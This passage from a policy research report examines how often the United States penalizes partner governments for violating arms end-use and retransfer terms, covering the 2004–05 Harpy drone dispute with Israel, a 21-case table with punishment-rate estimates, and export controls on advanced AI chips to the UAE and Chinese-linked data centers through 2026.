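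The Israeli Defense Ministry said the work was maintenance under the original contract. Its director general, Amos Yaron, told a parliamentary committee that it involved "spare parts, nothing beyond that", according to DefenceTalk. American officials believed it was an upgrade. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* explains that they particularly feared new sensors that might detect radars even when they were switched off. A drone with those sensors would threaten Taiwan's defenses and any American forces that came to help. The United States demanded that Israel not send the drones back.

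Whether a retransfer term applied depends on what Israel was putting into the drones. FlightGlobal reported that Israel claimed the old drones had gone to China with American consent, while the United States claimed the upgrade used new technology it had shared with Israel. If the American claim was right, Israel needed permission for the upgrade. Neither government has published enough to settle the question.

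American officials also said Israel had bypassed the system that the two governments had set up after the Phalcon affair to monitor Israeli sales to China. This complaint did not depend on where the parts came from. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reportedly believed that Yaron had concealed details of the work from him despite an explicit Israeli commitment (Globes' *It’s nothing like the Phalcon deal*). Ephraim Sneh, an Israeli lawmaker and former deputy defense minister, admitted "a series of mistakes" but said that Israeli officials "did not cheat".

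### What the United States withheld and demanded in 2005

The evidence is better for some of the American measures than for others:

- The Pentagon itself confirmed the suspension of information-sharing on the F-35. It still intended to sell Israel the finished jets, according to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*.
- The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the United States had also frozen work on high-tech equipment for ground troops. Pentagon spokesmen told AFP (2005) that the restrictions mostly concerned the F-35 and were "not a uniform freeze". The Arms Control Association later described several long-range development projects as suspended.
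- *Haaretz* also reported that Washington had demanded details of more than 60 deals with China, and that senior Pentagon officials were not taking the Israeli ministry's calls.
- Israeli television reported in December 2004 that Feith had demanded Yaron's resignation. Feith declined to comment on such claims. Israel's defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, at first backed Yaron, but Israel removed several other senior defense officials, and Yaron retired in 2005.
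- In June 2005 Israel's foreign minister apologized publicly. The United States then reportedly asked for a written apology from Mofaz and a new export law within 18 months, according to The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties*.

In May the House added to the pressure by passing a bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from a company that sold arms to China.

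In August the two defense ministries signed a classified understanding on future Israeli sales to sensitive countries, particularly China. Israel agreed to consult Washington closely, tighten its controls and pass new legislation. It was also to end the Harpy deal and compensate China. A Pentagon spokesman said that the understanding "doesn't create any veto power for the United States" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*), but the Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* said it was believed to give Washington an effective veto over some sales, and Evron writes that certain exports to China needed American approval. Whatever the text says, Israel had just spent months shut out of a major project and would probably not have gone ahead with a sale over an American objection.

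The Pentagon restored cooperation in stages. In October, Air & Space Forces Magazine relayed a report that the F-35 restriction would last until Israel's parliament passed the export law. But Israel rejoined the project in November, before the law passed. Globes' *Israel back in F-35 fighter project* reported that it rejoined immediately after Mofaz met Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

The suspension counts as a punishment if the broken promise was the one to keep Washington informed. Whether it punished an unauthorized retransfer is less clear, because the United States never publicly established that one had occurred. The Pentagon could also justify the suspension as a precaution, since a government that suspects a partner of leaking technology has good reason to stop sharing it. The pressure on Yaron and the demand for a written apology are harder to explain as precautions.

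### Israel's new export law and agency

Until 2006, a single unit of Israel's Defense Ministry both promoted arms exports and licensed them. It mainly considered whether a sale would endanger Israel or help its arms industry, and other ministries did not always hear about its decisions. American officials blamed this arrangement for both the Phalcon and Harpy disputes.

In mid-2006 Israel's Ministry of Defense moved licensing to a new body, the Defense Exports Control Agency. The next year parliament passed the *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2007), whose purposes include national security, foreign relations and international obligations. The law gave the Foreign Ministry a formal role, required licenses for more activities and adopted the control lists of international regimes that Israel had not formally joined. It was in force by the end of 2007, though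 officials had not finished writing all the regulations, according to an American embassy cable published by Scoop.

American pressure was probably the main reason for the reform, but Globes (2006) reported that work on the bill had begun before the Harpy crisis. The new agency was still part of the Defense Ministry, so selling arms and controlling them were only partly separated.

### Whether sales to China fell

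Israeli arms sales to China fell, but U.S. pressure was not the only cause. Sales had already declined in the 1990s, when China gained access to cheap, advanced Russian weapons. Analysts and officials told the Arms Control Association that sales fell further after the Phalcon cancellation. In 2005, however, the Forward reported that the two countries had renewed their cooperation and that Israel was still China's second-largest arms supplier.

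The Harpy affair ended Israel's arms sales to China, at least officially. Evron found that Israel cut its defense relations with China in 2005 and became stricter than Washington in some respects. Its Defense Ministry stopped Israeli companies from supplying security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, although other Western companies were active there. *Israel and American-Chinese Rivalry* (Eiran 2023) still described military ties as having halted in the early 2000s.

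Civilian trade kept growing, from about $860 million in 2000 to more than $8 billion in 2012. Much of what Israel sold was electronics, some of which could help China's armed forces. In early 2021, Israel's security service reportedly arrested at least 20 people for allegedly trying to sell attack drones to China without permission, according to China-MENA Connections. The arrests suggest that Israel was enforcing its rules, but that some dealers still thought illegal sales were worth the risk.

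### Whether leaks to rivals bring firmer punishment than misuse

| Item | Did an American retransfer term apply? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile technology | Yes, explicitly | Inspected the missiles and cleared Israel |
| Python-3 missile | Yes, in the American view; Israel disagreed | Withheld licenses for components |
| Lavi technology | Yes, if Israel passed on American technology | Investigated; no known penalty |
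| Phalcon radar | No | Pressed Israel to cancel the sale |
| Harpy drones as first sold | None known | No known penalty |
| Work on the Harpy drones in 2004 | Only if it used American technology | Suspended F-35 information-sharing and demanded new controls |

The best evidence that Washington treats leaks of military technology to rivals more severely than misuse of weapons comes from two decisions by George W. Bush's administration, less than two years apart. In 2005 it withheld F-35 information from Israel over a disputed repair of China's Harpy drones. By January 2007 it had made a preliminary finding against Israel over the use of cluster munitions in Lebanon, but it is not known to have imposed any penalty. The evidence of a violation was arguably stronger in the cluster munitions case, but improved Harpy drones in China's hands could have killed Americans.

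Other cases count against the claim. The embargo on Turkey, the harshest penalty, was for misusing American arms against Cyprus, although Congress had to force it on the President. Reagan withheld cluster munitions from Israel for six years, far longer than the F-35 suspension, though the munitions were easier for Israel to replace. When Pakistan moved its F-16s to unapproved bases, where Washington feared outsiders could study them, Washington only sent a letter.

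The earlier Israeli cases also fit the claim poorly, because they too involved China. Derek Mitchell, a former Pentagon official responsible for China policy, recalled that several Israeli re-exports of equipment built with American technology had caused concern but little action (The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*). By 2005 the Pentagon was much more worried about a war over Taiwan. Israeli officials admitted privately that they had not grasped how much American attitudes had changed.

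The evidence better supports a narrower claim that the United States is likely to act firmly when it thinks a particular sale would help a rival fight American forces, whether or not the sale breaks an American term. It may not punish a retransfer to the same rival if officials doubt the intelligence or consider the item unimportant.

Israel was also unusually easy to pressure, because it depended on American aid and technology and Washington was asking it only to give up a customer.

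## Counting how often violations were punished, and which ones

The share of violations the United States has punished is near zero or near half, depending on what one counts. Neither the President nor Congress made a formal determination under the AECA between 1976 and 2012, but presidents suspended some deliveries after three of six notices telling Congress of possible violations. Officials have not documented any of the 158 incidents on the Pentagon's recent list as substantial.

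All three results are accurate, but each would mislead someone who used it alone to judge the risk of punishment.

### Rules for counting

The table below covers 21 cases, under these rules:

- A case is an episode in which a publicly named country allegedly misused, passed on or failed to protect American arms or technology, and the US government treated the allegation as a possible breach of that country's promises.
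- A violation is confirmed if an American department judged that the country broke its terms, even privately or provisionally.
- A punishment is a material cost that the United States imposed because of the violation. A warning letter does not count, and neither does a hold on deliveries that ended in clearance.
- A punishment is marginal if it only delayed supplies for less than a year, if it is unclear whether an American term covered the item, or if sources disagree about whether the penalty took place.

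The rules exclude several well-known disputes. The United States withheld F-16s from Pakistan in 1990 because of its nuclear program, and bombs from Israel in 2024 because of an attack Israel was planning. No American term covered Israel's Phalcon radar, and nobody has publicly identified American weapons among those the UAE allegedly sent to Sudan. The rules also exclude Saudi airstrikes in Yemen, because the State Department could not show that it had ever investigated them as possible violations.

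| Case | Confirmed? | What the United States withheld | How long | Who forced it | What ended it | Punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Cyprus, 1974 | President and Congress disagreed | Nearly all arms, later only some | 44 months | Congress | Lack of results and loss of intelligence sites | Yes |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1982 | No | Cluster munitions | 6 years | Reagan | Israeli assurances | Yes |
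| Guatemala, Jeeps, 2018 | Yes | Equipment and training for border task forces | At least 3½ years for the Jeeps | Pentagon | Jeeps still in storage in September 2022 | Yes |
| Indonesia, East Timor, 1975 | No | New orders | About 7 months | Ford | End of a policy review | Marginal |
| Israel, Osirak, 1981 | No | 16 fighters | Up to 10 weeks | Reagan | End of a review, without a finding | Marginal |
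| Argentina, Falklands, 1982 | No | Deliveries on old orders | Almost 5 months | Reagan | Lifted after Britain retook the islands | Marginal |
| Israel, Python-3 missile, 1992 | Officials disagreed | Licenses for components | Unknown | State | Unknown | Marginal |
| Israel, Harpy drones, 2004 | Not publicly | F-35 information | About 7 months | Pentagon | Understanding on sales to China | Marginal |
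| Iraq, Abrams tanks, 2015 | In effect | Maintenance, by one account | At least 4 months, by that account | Executive | Unclear; Iraq recovered most of the tanks | Marginal |
| UAE, armored vehicles, 2019 | No; cleared | One delivery of vehicles | During an inquiry of about a year | Executive | Clearance | No |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1978 and 2006; Pakistan, F-16 bases, 2019 | Yes (2006 provisionally) | Nothing known | – | – | – | No |
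| Israel, Entebbe 1976, Tunis 1985 and Patriots 1992 | No; cleared | Nothing | – | – | – | No |
| Israel, Lebanon 1979 and Lavi technology 1995; Pakistan, Harpoons, 2009; Saudi Arabia, anti-tank missiles, 2019 | No | Nothing known | – | – | – | No |
| Israel, Gaza, 2024 | No; assurances judged credible | Nothing because of a violation | – | – | – | No |

Three of the 21 cases brought a clear punishment, six brought a marginal one and 12 brought none. "Marginal" describes how much the recipient lost, not how much its behavior changed. The short suspension over the Harpy, for example, changed Israel's conduct more than the long embargo changed Turkey's.

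Confirming a violation does not seem to have made punishment more likely. The table lists five confirmed violations, counting the provisional finding against Israel and the Pentagon's implicit one against Iraq, and only Guatemala's led to a clear punishment. The executive never confirmed the violations behind the other two clear punishments. A suspension is most useful early in a crisis, before investigators have finished. By the time American officials reached a conclusion about cluster munitions in Lebanon or F-16s in Pakistan, the fighting had been over for months.

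### No formal determinations from 1976 to 2012

The Congressional Research Service counted no determinations through March 2012, and there is no public record of one since. The evidence after that date is strongest for January 2019 to February 2025 and weaker for other years. According to GAO, State judged none of the government-to-government violations it reported to Congress in that period to be substantial.

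This count of zero gives a rate per year but not per violation, because nobody knows how many substantial violations took place. If the chance of a determination had been the same every year, 36 years without one would be surprising unless determinations normally came less often than about once every 12 years.

The figure indicates how often the United States uses its most formal penalty, but it is a poor guide to whether the United States will punish anyone, because all nine penalties in the table, clear or marginal, came about without a formal determination under section 3 of the AECA.

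### Three suspensions after six notices

The Congressional Research Service describes five notices to Congress after 1976 that a country "may" have committed a violation. Four concerned Israel (1978, 1979, 1981 and 1982) and one concerned Argentina (1982). The 1981 notice and both 1982 notices led to suspensions.

A sixth notice followed on January 29, 2007, when the Bush administration sent Congress a classified report on Israel's cluster munitions. State Department spokesman Sean McCormack insisted the finding was preliminary and said there "may likely could have been some violations", according to JTA's *Israel not likely to face sanction for breaching cluster bomb pact*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Dept. to report today on Israeli cluster-bomb use* (2007) reported a "contentious debate" within the administration about whether to penalize Israel. Some officials presumably wanted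 a penalty, but there is no sign that the administration imposed one.

Three suspensions after six notices is a rate of 50%. If each notice had the same independent chance of leading to a suspension, that result would not be very surprising for any chance between roughly 12% and 88% (the 95% confidence interval).

Even that range is too narrow, because the notices were not independent. Five of the six concerned Israel. Reagan ordered all three suspensions within about 13 months, while Carter ordered none after two notices and George W. Bush none after one. The same record could be read as a suspension rate of 100% under Reagan and zero under Carter and Bush.

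There may also be more than six notices, because the Congressional Research Service calls its examples "illustrative" and some notices are classified. State reportedly notified Congress about Pakistan's Harpoon missiles in 2009, and no known penalty followed. Including that notice lowers the rate to three in seven, or 43%, with an interval of about 10% to 82%. State also sent two written reports on transfer violations between 2019 and early 2025. Both were about the same unnamed country, and one may concern the violation that led State to pause aid. Adding both reports would give three or four penalties after nine notices.

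### No documented substantial violation among 158 incidents

The incidents on DSCA's list are far more numerous, so they seem to allow a more precise estimate. If all 158 were comparable and State had assessed each one, finding no substantial violation would imply an upper limit of about 2% on the true rate, with 95% confidence. (When something has not happened in a number of trials, dividing three by that number gives a quick estimate of the limit.)

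But the incidents vary widely in seriousness, and State had no readily available record of assessing most of them. Some of those without a documented assessment might have been substantial.

A low rate of substantial violations would not imply an equally low rate of punishment, because State can also punish lesser violations, as it probably did when it paused one country's aid. The punishment rate is less than 1% if that one known penalty is divided by 158, and 33% if it is divided by the three confirmed violations for which GAO obtained documents.

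### How selection distorts the rates

The rate of punishment is probably higher among well-known cases than among serious violations in general, because a US response helps make a case well known. A president's suspension of fighter jet deliveries makes news, but a warning letter may never become public. The public learned of the 2019 letter to Pakistan only because it leaked, and without the leak the table would have one fewer unpunished violation. The table also omits allegations that nobody investigated, such as those about the Saudi airstrikes.

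Hidden penalties, by contrast, make punishment look rarer than it was. An official can delay a license without explaining why, or give a false reason, as Henry Kissinger told officials to do over aircraft for Turkey in 1974.

A count of imposed penalties also misses threats, which can succeed without any visible penalty. For example, Israel cancelled the Phalcon sale after a congressman threatened $250 million of its aid, and Congress never had to withhold the money. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and economic sanctions, argues that a country that already gives aid to another can credibly threaten it with serious costs. It cites earlier research finding that a successful threat costs less than successful sanctions.

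Trivial incidents also distort DSCA's list. Nobody would expect the United States to suspend arms sales over a faulty lock, so counting such incidents lowers the apparent rate of punishment, even though leaving them unpunished isn't lenient.

Israel accounts for 12 of the 21 cases in the table. Because its relationship with Washington is unusual, patterns that hold for Israel might not hold for other kinds of buyers.

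The notices to Congress are the closest comparison for a serious violation that becomes public. They suggest that a suspension is possible but far from certain, and they don't support a much more precise estimate. For an ordinary incident on DSCA's list, a material penalty is very unlikely.

### Harm to the United States and the cost of a penalty

Three clear punishments are too few to test statistically what leads to punishment, especially because the possible causes overlap. Comparing the cases can still show which explanations fit poorly.

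The violations that were punished mostly harmed or threatened the United States or its close allies. Guatemala's Jeeps circled the American embassy, and improved Harpy drones in China could have killed American troops. Argentina attacked Britain. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus set it against Greece, another NATO member. The Iraqi tanks went to Iran-backed militias.

A later dispute with Turkey fits too. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) recounts that the United States and its partners expelled Turkey from the F-35 program after it bought Russian S-400 air defense systems. Turkey lost far more than most countries that misused American arms, but the table omits the case because buying a Russian weapon does not break an American end-use term.

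Harm to American interests does not fully explain which violations were punished. The United States cut off Israel's access to cluster munitions in 1982 because of harm to civilians in Beirut, not to Americans. A State official told GAO that he had not investigated an anti-tank missile that reached an adversary. Harm to American interests probably makes punishment more likely only if senior officials learn of it and take it seriously.

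Penalties also tend to fall on countries that depend on American aid or credit. Turkey, Israel, Guatemala and the unnamed country in GAO's audit all depended on one or the other. No country paying for its weapons entirely with its own money has clearly been punished, although Iraq may be an exception. The UAE received its armored vehicles after an inquiry, and Pakistan is to pay for its latest F-16 package itself.

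Withholding aid is easier than cancelling a purchase because the United States can spend the aid money on something else, whereas a cancelled purchase loses an American company a customer. The Cato Institute's *Risky Business* points out that every state and many congressional districts have defense companies, which have spent an average of more than $100 million a year on lobbying. A member of Congress who opposes a sale risks losing votes and donations. Cato wants the United States to sell far fewer weapons, so it has a reason to stress the industry's influence, but the incentives it describes are real.

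The risk of losing sales does not always prevent punishment, since Congress held up 24 fighters that Turkey was already paying for. But the low risk to American sales helps explain why the United States was so firm about Israel's exports to China. American companies lost nothing when Israel gave up a Chinese customer, and the Pentagon still intended to sell Israel finished F-35s even after it suspended sharing information about the jet.

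### Congress and publicity

Congress directly forced only one of the nine penalties, the embargo on Turkey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales*, Congress has never blocked a proposed arms sale through a joint resolution of disapproval. It can still pass a law to stop or change a sale at any point before delivery if it can overcome a veto.

Congressional pressure short of legislation may have helped in 1982. The House Foreign Affairs Committee opened hearings on Israel's use of American weapons on July 15. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration decided the same day that a violation "may" have occurred, and four days later it stopped shipping cluster munitions to Israel. But letters and calls for hearings achieved little in the UAE's case, which suggests that a president can usually ignore Congress until it is close to passing a law.

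The effect of publicity is harder to test, because the table includes only cases that became public. News reports help start investigations. CNN's report on Yemen led to a year-long inquiry, and State learned of some incidents on DSCA's list from the press. News reports do much less to bring about penalties, since heavy coverage of cluster munitions in 1978 and 2006 led to no known suspension. Penalties also don't require publicity, since State paused the unnamed country's aid without making the case public.

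### Whether Washington needs the recipient

A president has less reason to punish a government whose help the United States needs. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, tested this idea ("reverse leverage") against two alternatives. Under reverse leverage, large amounts of military aid are a sign that Washington depends on the recipient, for instance for bases, oil or intelligence. The first alternative was that governments cooperate more when they receive more military aid ("arms for influence"). The second was that recipients defy the United States to avoid looking like its puppets ("lonely superpower").

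The researchers measured cooperation from 1990 to 2004 with events data, which classify reported dealings between governments by how friendly or hostile they are. They also controlled for how closely each government's preferences already matched those of the United States, so that like-minded governments would not make aid look more effective than it was.

Aid and cooperation can influence each other, and the United States does not choose recipients at random. Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version of the study, addresses these problems by combining models that estimate both effects at once with models that adjust for who receives aid. These methods reduce the problems but can't rule out every hidden difference between recipients and other countries.

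The results mostly supported reverse leverage. Governments that received military aid cooperated less than those that received none, although some became more cooperative as their aid increased. The United States also did not punish defiance by cutting aid. Sullivan's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, reports that aid often rose after a government cooperated less and fell after it cooperated more.

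This is useful evidence that the United States often fails to use the leverage it appears to have. But the study measured cooperation in general, not whether recipients kept their end-use promises, and a government can be uncooperative at the UN while guarding its missiles well. The correlation could also have a different explanation. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) proposes one that treats counterterrorism assistance as a form of insurance.

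Turkey is the best example of reverse leverage in the table. It closed American intelligence sites, and Congress eased the embargo within three months. Pakistan received only a letter while Washington wanted its help against terrorism. Officials justified new vehicles for the UAE partly by calling the country a key ally. Cohen and Hoffman argue that the United States suffers from reverse leverage throughout the Middle East, even though it is the region's dominant arms seller.

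Allies can also resist pressure when the United States needs little from them, so need cannot be the whole explanation. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, used American archives to study what she calls "loyalty coercion". A smaller ally complains that Washington is mistreating or abandoning it. American officials worry that other allies will conclude the United States is unreliable, so they send weapons to prove otherwise.

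Spindel's successful example is Taiwan in the 1970s, when the United States was moving toward relations with mainland China and wanted to supply fewer arms to the island. In December 1972, after its overtures to China became public, the United States agreed to let Taiwan build the F-5E fighter, which Taiwan had been requesting for a year and a half. Annual sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even as Washington ended their defense treaty. Kissinger said that "the US does not need Taiwan" but worried about how other friendly countries would see a sudden reversal.

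Pakistan made similar complaints in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly without success. It was more strategically useful to Washington than Taiwan was, but it seemed a less loyal friend because it had courted China and criticized the American war in Vietnam. After Pakistan fought India over Kashmir in 1965, the United States imposed an arms embargo on it.

If Spindel is right, a record of loyalty may protect an arms buyer better than bases or oil. Her evidence is limited to two Cold War cases, chosen to show that the theory is plausible. It concerns how allies obtain weapons rather than how they escape penalties. The embargo on Turkey is hard to explain with her theory, since Turkey had been in NATO since 1952. But Ford and Kissinger did try to protect Turkey, and Congress had less reason than they did to worry about how other allies would react.

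### Whether the recipient can buy elsewhere

Opponents of suspensions often argue that if the United States doesn't sell a weapon, someone else will. The Trump administration used this argument when lawmakers voted in 2019 to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to the Stimson Center. Miller (2026) argues in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* that American officials' fear of Chinese, Russian and Iranian competition makes threats to switch suppliers more credible, which discourages Washington from attaching conditions.

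The Stimson Center's 2023 study lists five things that determine how hard it is to switch:

- how serious a military threat the country thinks it faces
- how much it can produce itself
- how many suppliers it already has
- whether other suppliers offer what it needs at a price, and on political terms, it can accept
- how far it can train, maintain and find spare parts without its old supplier

Switching fighter jets is much harder than switching rifles, because an air force also has to replace parts, workshops and training.

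Pakistan and Turkey both reduced their dependence on the United States without abandoning American weapons. Pakistan bought more from China during American suspensions. But for most of the Cold War, China could not offer equivalents to advanced American systems, and Pakistan has made concessions to keep its F-16s flying. Turkey bought mainly from other NATO countries when the United States restricted supplies. It also built up its own arms industry, which cut the imported share of its equipment from 70% to 30%.

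The threat to switch suppliers is thus partly a bluff in the short term, but repeated US suspensions make it more credible. The Stimson Center concludes that narrow suspensions are less likely than broad ones to drive a buyer away, though it based this on a short review of two countries and recommends larger studies. The finding still supports a small penalty over a complete cutoff in a case like Pakistan's.

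A country's view of its supplier may also matter. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, uses records from six supplier countries to examine how Iraq and Pakistan responded when their suppliers cut back. It identifies four responses: giving in, bargaining, enduring the loss and finding new suppliers. The choice depends on whether the recipient has another source and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security. Pakistan had reason to doubt its supplier's concern after 1990.

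A buyer's lack of substitutes predicts punishment only moderately well. The United States was fairly firm with Guatemala, which could not easily replace free Jeeps, and with Israel over F-35 technology, for which Israel had no equivalent source. But Reagan withheld cluster munitions from Israel even though Israel made its own, and nobody penalized Israel for using cluster munitions in 2006.

Buyers that depend on American arms do not always comply with American demands. During the dispute over Israel's sales to China, an Israeli official said that if Washington objected to sales to other countries too, "Israel will have no choice but to comply", according to Cato. Turkey also depended heavily on American equipment but refused to leave Cyprus, though Congress was asking for a much larger concession than the loss of an arms customer.

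### The case for quiet handling

Officials who prefer a private warning can cite research in their favor. In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) examined 191 U.S. attempts to influence recipients through arms transfers between 1950 and 1992, and tested 16 possible reasons for success or failure. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States made promises or offered rewards, when it sought a change in foreign policy, and when it supplied more of the recipient's arms. They also worked better with civilian governments and in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

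That favors rewards over penalties but does not prove that penalties are useless. Washington may save threats for its most stubborn disputes, where any method would probably fail. Miller reads the research differently and says that conditional aid tends to be the most effective way to influence partners. The two views are partly compatible, because a promise of weapons in return for better behavior is also a condition.

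Private handling has practical advantages too. The buyer's government can correct a mistake without admitting it in public, and its domestic opponents can't accuse it of surrendering to foreign pressure. The Chicago dissertation notes that recipients often see a cutoff as a deliberate insult. Maintaining the relationship may also preserve American access to the weapons, which matters most when the violation concerned their security, as with Pakistan's F-16s.

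Quiet handling also suits the many minor violations, where a penalty would add nothing once the recipient has fixed the problem.

The argument is weaker for serious violations, because private pressure works only if someone follows it up. The State Department has kept too few records to show that it generally follows up, so outsiders cannot tell a private warning that worked from one that the recipient ignored. Secret penalties also cannot deter other buyers, who never hear about them. Miller's main example of failed persuasion is Biden's approach to Israel during the war in Gaza. The Biden administration said that its close support gave it influence over how Israel fought, but Miller doubts that it restrained Israel much.

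Officials can also punish a violation privately, as the State Department did when it paused aid to the unnamed country. It could have done the same for Pakistan's violation, for instance by delaying the next support package until American specialists had inspected the bases.

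## The terms on exported AI chips and the power to enforce them

Advanced AI chips are commercial goods with military uses, not weapons, so the AECA does not cover them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the terms for exporting them. BIS can stop a shipment or blacklist a buyer, and the Justice Department can prosecute smugglers.

The two departments used these powers against individuals and companies in 2025 and 2026. There is no public sign that they penalized a partner government over diverted chips. In July 2026 BIS allowed the UAE government to receive AI chips without a license.

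### How chip terms differ from arms terms

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations continue to apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, so a buyer may need a license to send it to another country (a reexport) or to hand it to another user in the same country (an in-country transfer). These rules serve much the same purpose as the retransfer terms on weapons.

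AI chip exports differ from government-to-government arms sales mainly in who is bound by the terms. In an arms sale, the foreign government signs the letter of offer and acceptance. The buyer of AI chips is usually a company, whose obligations come from the regulations and the conditions on a particular license. A foreign government may also make commitments in an agreement with the United States, but the regulations set no penalty for a government that breaks those commitments.

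The Biden administration tried to involve foreign governments more directly. Its 2024 program for approved data centers required the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

BIS can license sales of AI chips to China, so a chip's presence there does not prove a violation unless it was exported without a license. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began deciding them case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

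Congress also learns less about chip violations than about arms violations. The Commerce Department doesn't have to report particular violations, as section 3 of the AECA requires for arms. Instead, it must send Congress a report by December 31 each year that summarizes enforcement and end-use monitoring in the previous fiscal year, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*. A diversion in October, the first month of the fiscal year, could therefore go unreported for almost 15 months and then appear only in a summary.

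A 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report annually to Congress on end-use checks and on license applications involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several bills on export controls, including controls on advanced chips, in April 2026. Congress does not appear to have since required the department to report individual violations.

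### The Gulf agreements and licenses of 2025

The Biden administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, while tightening controls on chips generally, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

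That month President Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. A preliminary deal would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf. Many of the chips were meant for a huge data center campus that G42 and large American cloud companies would run. Saudi Arabia reached its own AI agreement with Washington around the same time, and its state-backed company Humain also wanted chips. Both countries then waited months for export licenses.

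The Commerce Department approved the first large sales in November 2025, letting G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Each company's limit was 7% of the yearly number in the UAE's preliminary deal.

The department said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. The American Security Project, a think tank, urged BIS to clarify what it required of Emirati and Saudi firms. It suggested adopting proposals from the Carnegie Endowment, such as making the firms follow American cybersecurity standards and report their security measures. One known condition of the licenses limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, according to Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

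Unpublished conditions can still bind a company, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has broken them. Buyers of American weapons, by contrast, sign a standard letter that anyone can read.

### License-free chips for the UAE, July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that consists mainly of NATO members and other close allies. The text of the rule is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It allows three sets of recipients in the UAE to receive advanced AI chips without a license:

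- agencies of the UAE government, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Government agencies and the American companies can also get many other sensitive goods without individual licenses, including some military items, but G42 and Core42 received approval only for computing equipment.

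BIS gave several reasons for easing export controls for the UAE. The UAE had worked with the United States against Iran and its allies, and had recently supported Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Emirati investment in the United States exceeded $1 trillion. BIS also called the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers.

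The rule praises the UAE for helping to counter the Houthis but does not mention the American armored vehicles that reached militias in Yemen or the UAE's reported arming of the RSF in Sudan.

Other companies in the UAE still need a license or must apply for approval, and every end user of a license-free shipment must be approved. The UAE government's approved status does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors, so a ministry would need a license to hand its chips to an unapproved state company. BIS's separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply, even to approved recipients.

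The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts first. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The deadline gives BIS some leverage, because the companies lose their status if BIS does nothing. With an open-ended approval, officials would have to decide to revoke an important partner's status.

The UAE is the only member of its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Leber and colleagues conclude that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. They add that the earlier limits on Chinese remote access lapsed because the limits were conditions of licenses that the UAE's approved buyers no longer needed.

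A license condition is easier to enforce than the UAE's general commitment to preventing diversion, which BIS would cite in response. A condition gives officials a specific term to check and a license to revoke. A better argument for the rule is that turning G42 into a mostly American-owned company would give Washington more control over it than a license does, but in July that change was still only promised.

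Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licenses.

### Data centers that serve Chinese companies, November 2026

BIS had long required a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located, and it reminded exporters of this in May 2026 guidance (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company could try to get around the requirement by renting computing power from someone else's data center. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses these rentals.

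According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so around 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

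The rule also covers changes of use. If an operator buys chips for its own research and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a license, even if it was not party to the original sale. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

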